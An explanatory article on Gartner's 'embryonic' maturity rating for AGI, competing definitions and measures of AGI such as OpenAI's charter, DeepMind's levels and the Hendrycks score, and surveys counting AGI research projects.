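# How mature is AGI research? The "embryonic" rating and the programmes behind it

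## What "embryonic" means and who applied it to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. Google, IBM and OpenAI are among the companies that openly pursue it.

The research firm Gartner gave AGI its lowest maturity rating, "embryonic", in 2024 and again in 2025. Gartner sells technology research and advice to organisations. Its readers are mostly business technology managers, especially chief information officers (CIOs), who decide what to buy now, what to try out and what to leave alone for a few years. Gartner (2025) says it profiles more than 2,000 technologies and frameworks each year. It places them on charts called Hype Cycles, and advertises more than 130 of these in *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*.

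The charts are expert opinion. According to the public abstract of *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese edition of that year's AI chart, Gartner based it on research, surveys and conversations with technology suppliers and its own clients. In a notice at the foot of the page, Gartner warns readers not to take its opinions as statements of fact.

### The curve and its five phases

A Hype Cycle plots technologies as dots along a curve. The vertical axis measures expectations, and the horizontal axis relates those expectations to an innovation's proven value over time. The curve rises sharply, drops, then climbs more gently and levels off.

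Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) defines the curve's five phases in an appendix. At the Innovation Trigger, a breakthrough, demonstration or product launch attracts interest from the press and the industry. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, technology leaders push the innovation to its limits, with some successes but more failures. Gartner says that only conference organisers and publishers make money at this point. In the Trough of Disillusionment, the innovation falls short of expectations and goes out of fashion. On the Slope of Enlightenment, a wider range of organisations learns by experiment where it works, and off-the-shelf tools make it easier to use. At the Plateau of Productivity, the benefits are clear and adoption grows quickly. About 20% of the target audience has adopted the technology, or is adopting it, when this phase begins.

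Gartner says innovations often take three to five years to move along the curve, and some drop off along the way. Whether technologies actually follow such a curve is disputed.

### Four ratings

A dot's place on the curve reflects one judgement. Gartner also gives each technology four ratings, and it is easy to run them together.

The benefit rating has four grades, from low to transformational. A transformational technology enables new ways of doing business across industries and changes how those industries work. Market penetration is the share of the target audience that already uses the technology, in bands such as "less than 1%" or "5% to 20%". The maturity level describes the state of the technology and its market. Years to mainstream adoption is Gartner's estimate of how long the technology will take to reach the Plateau of Productivity. In the 2024 report, each technology's entry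 begins with its benefit rating, market penetration and maturity level, while the years to adoption are in the Priority Matrix, a separate table near the front.

"Embryonic" belongs to the maturity scale, which has seven levels. In slightly shortened form, Gartner's criteria are:

| Maturity level | State of the technology | Products and vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Embryonic | In laboratories | None |
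| Emerging | Vendors begin to sell it; industry leaders run pilots and deployments | First generation; high price; much customisation |
| Adolescent | Capabilities and know-how are maturing; uptake goes beyond early adopters | Second generation; less customisation |
| Early mainstream | Proven; vendors, technology and adoption change rapidly | Third generation; more ready-made methods |
| Mature mainstream | Robust; vendors and technology change little | Several dominant vendors |
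| Legacy | Unsuitable for new developments; migration costs hold back replacement | Vendors concentrate on maintenance revenue |
| Obsolete | Rarely in use | Second-hand market only |

These criteria are mostly commercial. From the second level up, a technology advances as vendors sell it, customers adopt it and the products go through new generations. Scientific understanding hardly counts, and the appendix has no scoring procedure that would let an outsider check a rating.

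The ratings also vary independently. Composite AI, which combines several AI techniques in one system, was early mainstream in 2024, with 20% to 50% of its audience using it, yet Gartner placed it in the earliest phase of the curve. Embodied AI, in which developers design an AI agent together with the physical or virtual body through which it acts, was embryonic, with under 1% penetration, but Gartner expected it to reach mainstream adoption in two to five years. An embryonic rating therefore doesn't by itself mean that a technology is far off. Gartner's estimate of how far off AGI is appears in the years-to-adoption rating.

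Gartner also applies the lowest level more loosely than the table suggests. Five of the twelve technologies in the rising phase of the 2024 chart were rated embryonic: AGI, embodied AI, quantum AI, multiagent systems (several AI agents working together) and AI-ready data (data that an organisation can show to be fit for a particular AI use). According to the table, an embryonic technology has no vendors. But the entry for AI-ready data lists ten sample vendors, including Databricks and Microsoft, and puts market penetration at 1% to 5%. The entry for AGI lists Aigo, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as sample vendors. The most likely explanation for AGI is that Gartner counts companies that research a technology as vendors of it, since none of the five was selling something that Gartner recognised as AGI. That doesn't explain the entry for AI-ready data, which organisations were already paying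 for. In practice, the lowest level seems to range from technologies that a few per cent of customers already use to one that Gartner itself calls hypothetical.

Gartner's analysts also use the word informally. In APMdigest's *Gartner emergent AI will have a profound impact on business and society*, the Gartner analyst Melissa Davis described the contents of the 2023 Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies as "embryonic technologies", riskier to deploy but potentially more rewarding for early adopters. That chart included generative AI, and ChatGPT was already on the market, so she evidently meant "at an early stage". Readers therefore can't assume that the word refers to the maturity level when it appears in a press quotation.

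### The AGI entry of June 2024

Gartner published its 2024 AI Hype Cycle on 17 June 2024. The analyst Pieter den Hamer wrote the section on AGI, which is about a page long. He defines AGI as the "(currently hypothetical) intelligence of a machine" that can accomplish any intellectual task a human can perform. He also describes it as a trait of future autonomous systems that would match or outdo people at reaching goals in many physical or simulated settings.

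His ratings were:

| Rating | AGI, June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Benefit | Transformational |
| Market penetration | Less than 1% of target audience |
| Maturity level | Embryonic |
| Years to mainstream adoption | More than 10 |

No other transformational technology in that report had a wait of more than ten years. The penetration figure of "less than 1%" is not very informative, because nobody can adopt a hypothetical technology and this is the lowest band the report uses. The transformational rating describes what AGI would do to industries if it existed.

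AGI is the last entry in the rising phase, just before the technologies at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. If the entries follow the order of the curve, as they appear to, AGI was close to the peak even though it had the lowest maturity rating.

That would fit the text, because much of the entry is about hype. Den Hamer tells organisations that in the short term they need to know about the excitement around AGI, which stokes fears and unrealistic expectations of current AI. He thought this anticipation was already speeding up regulation and affecting people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it.

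Den Hamer names five drivers. The first is the progress of generative AI and its underlying large models, which he credits to the scaling of deep learning (training ever larger neural networks) and to abundant data and computing power. The second is that companies such as Google, IBM and OpenAI discuss and research AGI in public, which makes it seem within reach, although their definitions differ greatly. The third is the human taste for lofty goals, such as powered flight. The fourth is the habit of treating machines like people, which ChatGPT's humanlike replies and success in exams have encouraged. The fifth is that complex AI systems do things nobody explicitly programmed, so people credit them with understanding. Many philosophers and scientists think this goes too far or is very uncertain, but den Hamer holds that it has brought media attention, calls for regulation and great eagerness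 to invest.

Only the progress of generative AI is a technical driver, and even there den Hamer says that the advances drive "considerable hype about AGI". The other drivers explain why people believe in AGI, talk about it and fund it. Funding may eventually produce the technology, but the list offers little evidence about how near AGI is.

The argument for a low rating depends more on the obstacles. Den Hamer holds that current AI is unreliable, opaque and limited in its reasoning, and that deep learning will not easily overcome these faults because it is probabilistic by nature. He thinks more data or computing power for bigger models is unlikely to fix them, "let alone to achieve AGI". Current AI would need to be combined with other approaches, and he suggests knowledge graphs (explicit maps of entities and how they relate), multiagent systems, simulations, evolutionary algorithms and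 causal AI (which models cause and effect). He expects that innovations "yet unknown" will also be necessary.

This substantive technical forecast dates from June 2024. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (2025) credits a newer class of reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with letting organisations automate more complex tasks than chatbots could. Den Hamer's remark about limited reasoning describes earlier models.

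Scientists also have little agreement on what "intelligence" and "understanding" mean, or on how to interpret AGI. Den Hamer concludes that claims to have built AGI are hard to validate while human intelligence remains poorly understood. Even with an agreed definition, engineering work would remain, so he thinks AGI, as he defines it, is unlikely to emerge in the near future.

His remaining obstacle is what might happen if AGI arrived. He foresees job losses, an arms race, a serious public backlash and arguments over the legal rights of AI, and he thinks rules to ban or control AGI are likely to appear soon. These are obstacles to the acceptance of AGI and have no bearing on whether a laboratory can build it.

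He advises readers to talk to stakeholders and keep expectations realistic, since people may be too frightened of future AI or too excited about what current AI can do. He also suggests watching for scientific breakthroughs that might signal AGI, while continuing to use current AI and learn from it. Because current AI already carries risks of bias and unreliability, he recommends preparing for regulation and setting up internal governance. He does not tell companies to pilot AGI or budget for it, so in practice the 2024 rating meant that Gartner's customers had nothing to buy and should follow developments.

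### The 2025 editions

Gartner sells its full reports to clients, so the public evidence for AGI's 2025 rating is second-hand. Spotlight AR (2025), summarising the 2025 AI Hype Cycle, reports that Gartner still rated AGI as embryonic and more than ten years from mainstream adoption. The definition had changed slightly, to a machine capability that can match or surpass humans across all cognitive tasks, and AGI was still described as "currently hypothetical". The worries were much the same: overly optimistic expectations, existential fears, and the question of who will build and control increasingly powerful systems.

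Gartner (2025), which announced that chart on 5 August, named AI agents and AI-ready data as its two fastest-advancing technologies and put both at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Fourteen months earlier, AI-ready data had been rated embryonic, like AGI. Its new position on the chart doesn't reveal its new maturity level, but it does show that a technology with the lowest maturity rating can reach the Peak within fourteen months.

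AGI also appears on a separate chart, the Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, which draws on everything Gartner profiles, not only AI. BigDATAwire reported in September 2025 that AGI had slid backward on that year's chart and kept its timeline of more than ten years. The outlet gave no reason for the slide. The chart's vertical axis measures expectations, so the slide doesn't show that AGI research lost ground. A technology can also move backward while its market is busy. In 2024 Gartner moved cloud AI services back on the AI chart after a rush of new products reached the market and customers had trouble with capacity, reliability and cost. Gartner thought these problems might be growing pains.

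The timeline also deserves some caution. Gartner said the 2025 emerging technologies could deliver transformational benefits within two to ten years, but it rated AGI at "more than ten years". That category is the last column of the table and has no upper limit, so it could mean eleven years or fifty. Gartner can also revise its estimates from one edition to the next. On the same chart, it shortened the estimate for machine customers (devices and software that buy things on someone's behalf) from more than ten years to between five and ten.

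### What is known of 2026

AGI's rating for 2026 is unknown. Gartner (2026) published a public page on the new AI Hype Cycle on 1 October, and AGI does not appear on it. The page focuses on whether companies can account for what their AI systems do and what they cost. By Gartner's figures, only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, while more than 60% expect to within two years. A non-exhaustive search in early October 2026 found no AGI entry from the full edition.

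The silence is weak evidence that Gartner has dropped AGI from the chart, because its 2025 announcement of the emerging technologies didn't discuss AGI either, and AGI was on that year's chart. The entry may be unchanged, have a new rating, or be gone. Until someone with access to the report publishes the answer, "embryonic" can be quoted only as Gartner's 2025 rating.

Public accounts of Gartner's other 2026 charts don't settle the question. Digital Today, drawing on a report in The Register, wrote that Gartner had assessed 30 technologies for its Generative AI Hype Cycle and found none at the Plateau of Productivity. Gartner Japan released a chart of future-oriented infrastructure on 2 September. ITmedia's account of it, *Gartner、2026年版「未来志向型インフラ」ハイプサイクル発表 注目すべき技術は？* (2026), lists physical AI, agentic AI and machine customers at the Peak but does not mention AGI.

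A second Japanese chart, covering cloud and AI, followed on 28 September and has an entry closer to AGI. According to ITmedia's *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期” 2026年、「過度な期待」のピークにある5項目とは？* (2026), Gartner placed "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced AI models, at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. The Gartner analyst Tadaaki Mataga told companies that they now had to decide which of these models to adopt and under what governance, and no longer whether to adopt them. Gartner listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI as developers of frontier AI. OpenAI and Google were also among the sample vendors for AGI on den Hamer's 2024 list, so Gartner has listed the same two companies both for models that customers should already be choosing between and for a technology that did not yet exist.

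## What exactly is being rated

Gartner can list OpenAI and Google under both headings because people use "AGI" for more than one thing. Strictly, AGI is the ability of a machine to do whatever people do with their minds. People also use the term for research that aims to achieve this ability, and some writers apply it to the general-purpose models that these companies already sell.

"Embryonic" doesn't fit the finished capability, the research and the models equally well. Nobody has built the capability, even in a laboratory, so Gartner's lowest maturity level is, if anything, too generous. The scale has no level for technologies that don't exist. The research does take place in laboratories, but so does most research, so readers would learn little about its progress from the rating. The models have vendors and paying customers, so they aren't embryonic by Gartner's criteria.

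In his 2024 entry, den Hamer was fairly clearly rating the capability, because he defined AGI as a hypothetical intelligence and a trait of future systems. Gartner's analysts can also rate a field of research. In the same Gartner report, two of his colleagues introduced quantum AI as "an embryonic field of research".

Other writers use "embryonic" for existing models. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) sorts AGI into three levels, calls the lowest "Embryonic AGI", and places the best AI systems of the time there because they matched or beat people on particular benchmarks. So "AGI is embryonic" can mean either that AGI doesn't exist or that its first form already exists.

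The AGI entry's five sample vendors add to the confusion, since an embryonic technology should have none. The other four embryonic technologies in the 2024 report also have sample vendors: eight each for quantum AI and multiagent systems, nine for embodied AI and ten for AI-ready data. The five names are therefore poor evidence that anyone was selling AGI in 2024. They do show that the entry mixes two subjects, because it rates the maturity of a capability that nobody has but lists companies doing research as its vendors.

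### Gartner's ratings of the models on sale

The 2024 report also covers what these companies were selling, generative AI and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses). Gartner placed these two to five years from mainstream adoption, and AGI more than ten years away on the same chart. It judged that generative AI had already passed the Peak of Inflated Expectations.

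Generative AI was widely adopted by 2026. Hwang (2026), who relayed The Register's account of Gartner's generative AI chart in Digital Today, wrote that foundation models were advancing rapidly and that more than half of target markets had adopted "them". "Them" could mean the foundation models or applications such as coding assistants, which Gartner placed on the Slope of Enlightenment. The difference matters little here, because the applications run on the models.

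Hwang also reports that Gartner rated generative models built for a single field, such as medicine or law, as adolescent, two levels above embryonic. Although adoption was above half for some technologies, nothing on the chart had reached the Plateau of Productivity, so Gartner evidently requires proof of value as well as users.

In September 2026 Gartner Japan placed "frontier AI", the most advanced models, at the Peak. According to ITmedia, Gartner regards these models as a core technology for companies' competitiveness and countries' technological sovereignty, and credits them with changing software development, research and the automation of business processes. It also warns of risks to buyers, including dependence on particular vendors, price changes, new laws and geopolitical limits on supply. ITmedia reports the phase of the curve but no maturity level, so we can't conclude that Gartner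 considers frontier AI mature. But a technology with competing vendors and unstable prices clearly exists outside the laboratory, so calling ChatGPT or its rivals "embryonic" contradicts Gartner.

Gartner can keep AGI separate from these models because its definition of AGI is so demanding. The newer version, in Gartner's *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold*, covers all cognitive tasks and adds that AGI will learn and adapt on its own, in both physical and virtual environments. Because AGI must handle all cognitive tasks, a single lasting weakness is enough to keep it hypothetical, however good the models become at everything else. The rating could therefore stay at "embryonic" through years of rapid progress and change only when the last weakness was gone.

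Other definitions draw the line elsewhere.

### OpenAI's economic definition

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system has to work largely unsupervised and outperform people, whereas most definitions only require it to match them. However, it has to outperform them only at most work, not all of it. The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, or whether the humans are average workers or specialists.

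*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) examines this definition along with eight others. The researchers liked its focus on what a system can do, regardless of how, and thought economic value offered a possible yardstick. But some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. Economic value also seems to require deployment, and a system that can do a job might not be deployed because of the law, say, or public opinion.

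It's also unclear whether "work" includes physical work. Morris and colleagues think it doesn't, because OpenAI shut its robotics division in 2021, but that is weak evidence about the meaning of a document written three years earlier.

OpenAI may have used a different threshold in private. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could reach that figure with a product that falls well short of what the charter describes, or build what it describes without ever reaching that figure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has moved away from sharp thresholds. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's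 the Finish Line?*, he said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and doubted that people would agree even on the year it arrived.

### DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues wanted to replace the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels, like those used for self-driving cars. They drew six principles from the nine definitions. A definition should concern capabilities rather than inner processes, so it should not require consciousness. It should cover both how well a system performs and how widely. It should include cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not require physical ability. The potential to do a task should count, even if the system has not been deployed to do it. The test tasks should be realistic ones that people value. The definition should describe stages on the way to AGI as well as the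 endpoint.

They then set up a grid. One axis is generality, which is either narrow (a clearly bounded set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). The other is performance:

| Level | Performance on most tasks in the range | General systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None by AI | People working through software, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
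| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | None yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system's level depends on its minimum performance across most tasks, so a few excellent results don't raise it. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated the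 chatbots "Emerging AGI", which is unrelated to Gartner's maturity level of the same name.

The grid explains much of the disagreement about whether AGI exists, since people who say it has arrived and people who say it is a long way off may agree about what current systems can do but have different rows in mind. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues place that definition at Emerging. They think Competent probably best fits many of the older definitions, and they put the definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional, three levels above Emerging.

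The grid's main weakness is the lack of tests for placing systems on it. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate and say that unambiguous ones would need a standard set of tasks. The general column is also crude. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note that the systems of about 2024 were still only Emerging AGI by these standards, and they offer a finer scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that generality shouldn't be all or nothing and proposed five degrees of it, based on how many kinds of task an agent masters.

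### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify AGI, which they define as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of statistical work on which mental test scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of it has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks's group left out the six physical or sensory ones.

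Each of the remaining ten domains is worth 10 points, which the group divides among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what others believe), and one each for planning and adapting to unstated rules. A grader gives the system tasks modelled on human tests, judges whether it can do them and adds up the points. A total of 100 means AGI. There is no fixed set of questions, so graders may use the best tests available at the time. They should reword the questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals.

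Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
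| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained. The scores for storage, retrieval and speed didn't change. The zero for storage is the most serious of these, because the domain covers the ability to keep learning from experience. One sample task is to recall what a user discussed with someone the day before. Developers compensate for the lack of storage by giving models very long inputs, and for false recollections by connecting models to search tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality.

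Critics have focused on the total score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still earns nine points towards AGI, and he doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. He also objects that evaluators test each system only once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain can make up for the absence of another. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

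The choice of domains matters just as much. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calculates generality as half the average of a system's cognitive marks plus half its mark for sensing and moving. A program with perfect cognitive marks and no body would score 0.5 out of 1 on that formula, but could score 100 out of 100 on the one from Hendrycks's group.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They describe equal weighting as one of many reasonable choices, warn that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the profile along with the total. In August 2026 their project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* relies on their published table too. The 57 therefore dates from October 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues thought then that a score of 100 was unlikely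 within a year, and they have published nothing since that would show how close the field came.

### GPT-5.5 under the three definitions

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a useful test case. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, ranked it first on its general index in April 2026. Newer models have since overtaken it, so its abilities are a minimum for the best current models.

Under the charter, the answer is either "no" or "not shown". If "economically valuable work" includes physical jobs, GPT-5.5 fails, since it has no body. If it covers only desk work, the model's results are suggestive. GPT-5.5 led the firm's GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks, with an Elo rating of 1785. But Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and ranking first among models doesn't prove that a model beats people. If deployment counts, it is hard to argue that AI was doing most of the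 work, since Gartner found that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents in 2026.

GPT-5.5 rates as Emerging or Competent on DeepMind's grid, depending on the grader. GPT-5 had already scored full marks in mathematics, one of the weaknesses that Morris and colleagues named in 2023, so GPT-5.5 is probably competent or better at many tasks. Without the missing benchmark, no one can say whether those make up most cognitive tasks. The general column also includes learning new skills, and GPT-5's zero for memory storage counts against a Competent rating.

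Nobody has published a Hendrycks score for GPT-5.5. It would probably be above GPT-5's 57, but better factual recall would probably add little. GPT-5.5 had the highest factual accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded, but GPT-5 was already only one point short of full marks for general knowledge. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), and GPT-5.5 trailed its leading rivals on Artificial Analysis's measure of this, which suggests a small gain there too. If a grader still gave zero for memory storage, the total couldn't exceed 90.

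The grader would also have to decide what counts as the system. Hendrycks's group thinks a search tool hides a weak memory. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that evaluators should instead test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use and companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the harness (the software around it).

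GPT-5.5 doesn't clearly reach AGI under any of these definitions, unless one counts Emerging AGI, the first level on DeepMind's grid. That level was already in public use in 2023, with vendors and customers, so Gartner's "embryonic" label would be false of it. The label still fits under the charter's definition or Gartner's own, because nobody sells AGI in either of those senses.

### Whether AGI is too vague to aim at

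Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think these disputes are a reason to drop AGI as the field's guiding goal. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse.

Three of the traps concern the quality of the science. A familiar word makes people think they share a goal when their ideas of it differ greatly. A vague goal leads to experiments that can't fail, because researchers can interpret almost any result afterwards as progress. "Generality" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, from the variety of tasks to performance on unfamiliar data, and researchers who don't choose between them put off decisions that will be harder to make later.

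The remaining traps are about who picks the goal and why. Any definition of intelligence involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having, even if it is presented as purely technical. A goal with little merit can catch on through money, fashion or luck; Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's economic definition and the pursuit of benchmark records as examples. People outside a few rich companies have little say, including the people AGI would affect, experts in other disciplines, and researchers who can't afford the computing power. The paper's remedy is for researchers to set specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more people help choose them.

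Researchers are trying to define AGI more carefully, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that this will solve the problem. They argue that people like AGI because it offers one grand vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that no careful definition will rid the word of its utopian and dystopian associations. They grant that DeepMind's levels help avoid a false impression of agreement, and that they can't rule out a version of AGI that escapes the traps. They also don't regard disagreement as a fault in itself, since privacy and fairness are contested ideas too.

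Later work has strengthened the reply on the scientific side. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and work mostly at Google DeepMind, say that earlier attempts, including Hendrycks's, lack robust comparisons with people. They propose testing ten mental faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report what percentage of the sample the system beats. A test could then refute the claim that a system is "human-level". This is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are missing for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

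*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) instead grades the definitions. The kind that Hendrycks's group uses does well on breadth, because psychologists fixed the list of domains in advance and a system can't pass by excelling at a convenient few. It gets only partial credit elsewhere, because it leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted qualifies. A revision could fix that specific fault, which suggests that "ill-defined" is too sweeping. Hendrycks's 32 co-authors include both Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, so people with very different expectations can agree on what would count as AGI.

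These replies rebut the charge that AGI can't be measured, but they do much less to settle who chooses the goal. Someone has to decide whether memory deserves a tenth of the marks, whether a body should count for half or for nothing, and whether the comparison is with secondary-school leavers or skilled professionals. These are judgements about what matters, and the results change with them. A maturity rating has the same problem, because until people agree on what AGI includes, they can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it has left the laboratory.

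### Gartner's five perspectives

In its guidance, Gartner tells business leaders that experts hold strong and conflicting opinions about AGI. It sorts those opinions into five perspectives without choosing between them.

Some people believe AGI is coming, citing rapid improvement, billions in investment and the hope of solving problems such as climate change. Others believe it's impossible because they think real intelligence requires a living body in a real environment. Gartner suggests that the second group test its view by checking whether hype dies down and progress slows.

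A third perspective is that AGI is unpredictable. Because intelligence is relative and depends on context, AGI may take a non-human form that people recognise only in hindsight. A fourth is that AGI is irrelevant and systems that solve hard problems in a single domain would be more useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hold a similar position, though they put more weight on who sets the goals. Finally, some enthusiasts treat AGI as a vision that can guide useful work even if nobody ever achieves it. Gartner would count AGI's appearance in the mission statements of diverse companies as one sign of this. OpenAI's mission statement has included AGI for years.

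Gartner's rating of "embryonic, more than ten years away" makes sense only if you think AGI will arrive at some point. If AGI is impossible, no number of years is right. If it's a vision, it is more useful to rate the work it inspires. The forecasts Gartner quotes also vary widely, from 2025 (attributed to Altman, and already past) and 2029 (Ray Kurzweil) to experts who expect nothing before 2050 and perhaps not by 2100. Gartner defines AGI as "currently hypothetical", but a few paragraphs later, under the unpredictable view, it allows that AGI "may already be here".

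## What counts as an AGI programme, and how many there are

The number of AGI programmes depends a good deal on the rule for counting them. Gartner named five sample vendors for AGI in 2024. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 active AGI projects. Four of Gartner's five vendors were among them in some form: OpenAI, Google (through DeepMind), Microsoft (through its research group Microsoft Research AI) and Aigo, which was then a product of AGi3, a firm with roughly 5 to 15 staff. IBM was not, because the researchers judged its brain-inspired chip project to be hardware work rather than an attempt to build AGI.

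### The 2017 and 2020 surveys

The 2020 survey came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and updated an earlier count by its director, Seth Baum. Debate about the risks of AGI had been mostly theoretical, and Baum wanted to know who was trying to build it. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects, using only public information. The institute's summary lists his sources: 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings, two online lists of projects, keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar, and what he already knew.

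Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the search between June and September 2020. They updated the journal and conference material, took suggestions from readers of the first survey, and added searches of Crunchbase (a company database) and GitHub (where programmers share code).

They counted a project if it called itself an AGI project or was doing research and development towards something considered to be AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence (AI well beyond human intelligence). They treated brain emulations, which are computer simulations of biological brains, as a kind of AGI. A project also had to show that it had been active between 2018 and 2020. A paper, blog post or website update was enough, even if it reported no technical progress. A group that had publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020.

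The survey made one large exception by leaving out projects that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many of these projects to examine one by one, and they would have outnumbered the rest. The survey therefore included OpenAI and DeepMind but not Google Brain, another of Google's research groups, even though Google Brain had done some AGI work with DeepMind. Fitzgerald and colleagues knew this was risky, because researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. If it could, the survey would have missed much of the relevant work. The exception looks worse now, since deep learning produced all the leading general-purpose models of 2026.

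For each project the researchers recorded seven attributes: the type of institution, whether the code was public, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement with AGI safety, and size. To compare the years fairly, they applied their 2020 rules to Baum's original 45 projects and also to the 70 that they now knew had been active in 2017:

| | 2017, original projects | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
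|---|---|---|---|
| **All projects** | **45** | **70** | **72** |
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Academic institution | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Small (up to about 5 full-time staff) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium (5 to 15) | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium (15 to 30) | 14 | 15 | 13 |
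| Medium-large (30 to 50) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large (50 or more) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The institution rows add up to more than the totals because a few projects are counted in two of them. The size classes are approximate, since the researchers also considered funding, publications and outside collaborators.

The United States led 32 of the 72 projects in 2020, China five and the United Kingdom four. Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland led three each, India two, and fifteen other countries one each. Two projects had no stated location. Including partner organisations raises the number of countries involved from 23 to 37, but the Human Brain Project, a European research consortium, was in 19 countries, so the total would probably be much lower without it.

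Thirty-three projects had published at least some of their code. Nine had identifiable military connections, mostly funding for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public evidence that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though a secret programme wouldn't have shown up. Eighteen projects had dedicated safety efforts, 12 acknowledged the issue without doing much about it, and four dismissed it. The researchers couldn't establish a position for the other 38.

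Nearly all of the increase from 45 projects in Baum's 2017 survey to 72 in the 2020 survey came from better searching. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 24 had already been active in 2017. The researchers found 14 of the 39 through Crunchbase, 11 through GitHub and one through a reader. Without these 26, the 2020 count would have been 46. The revised total for 2017 was 70 projects, and between the two surveys 13 ended and 15 began, which brought the total to 72.

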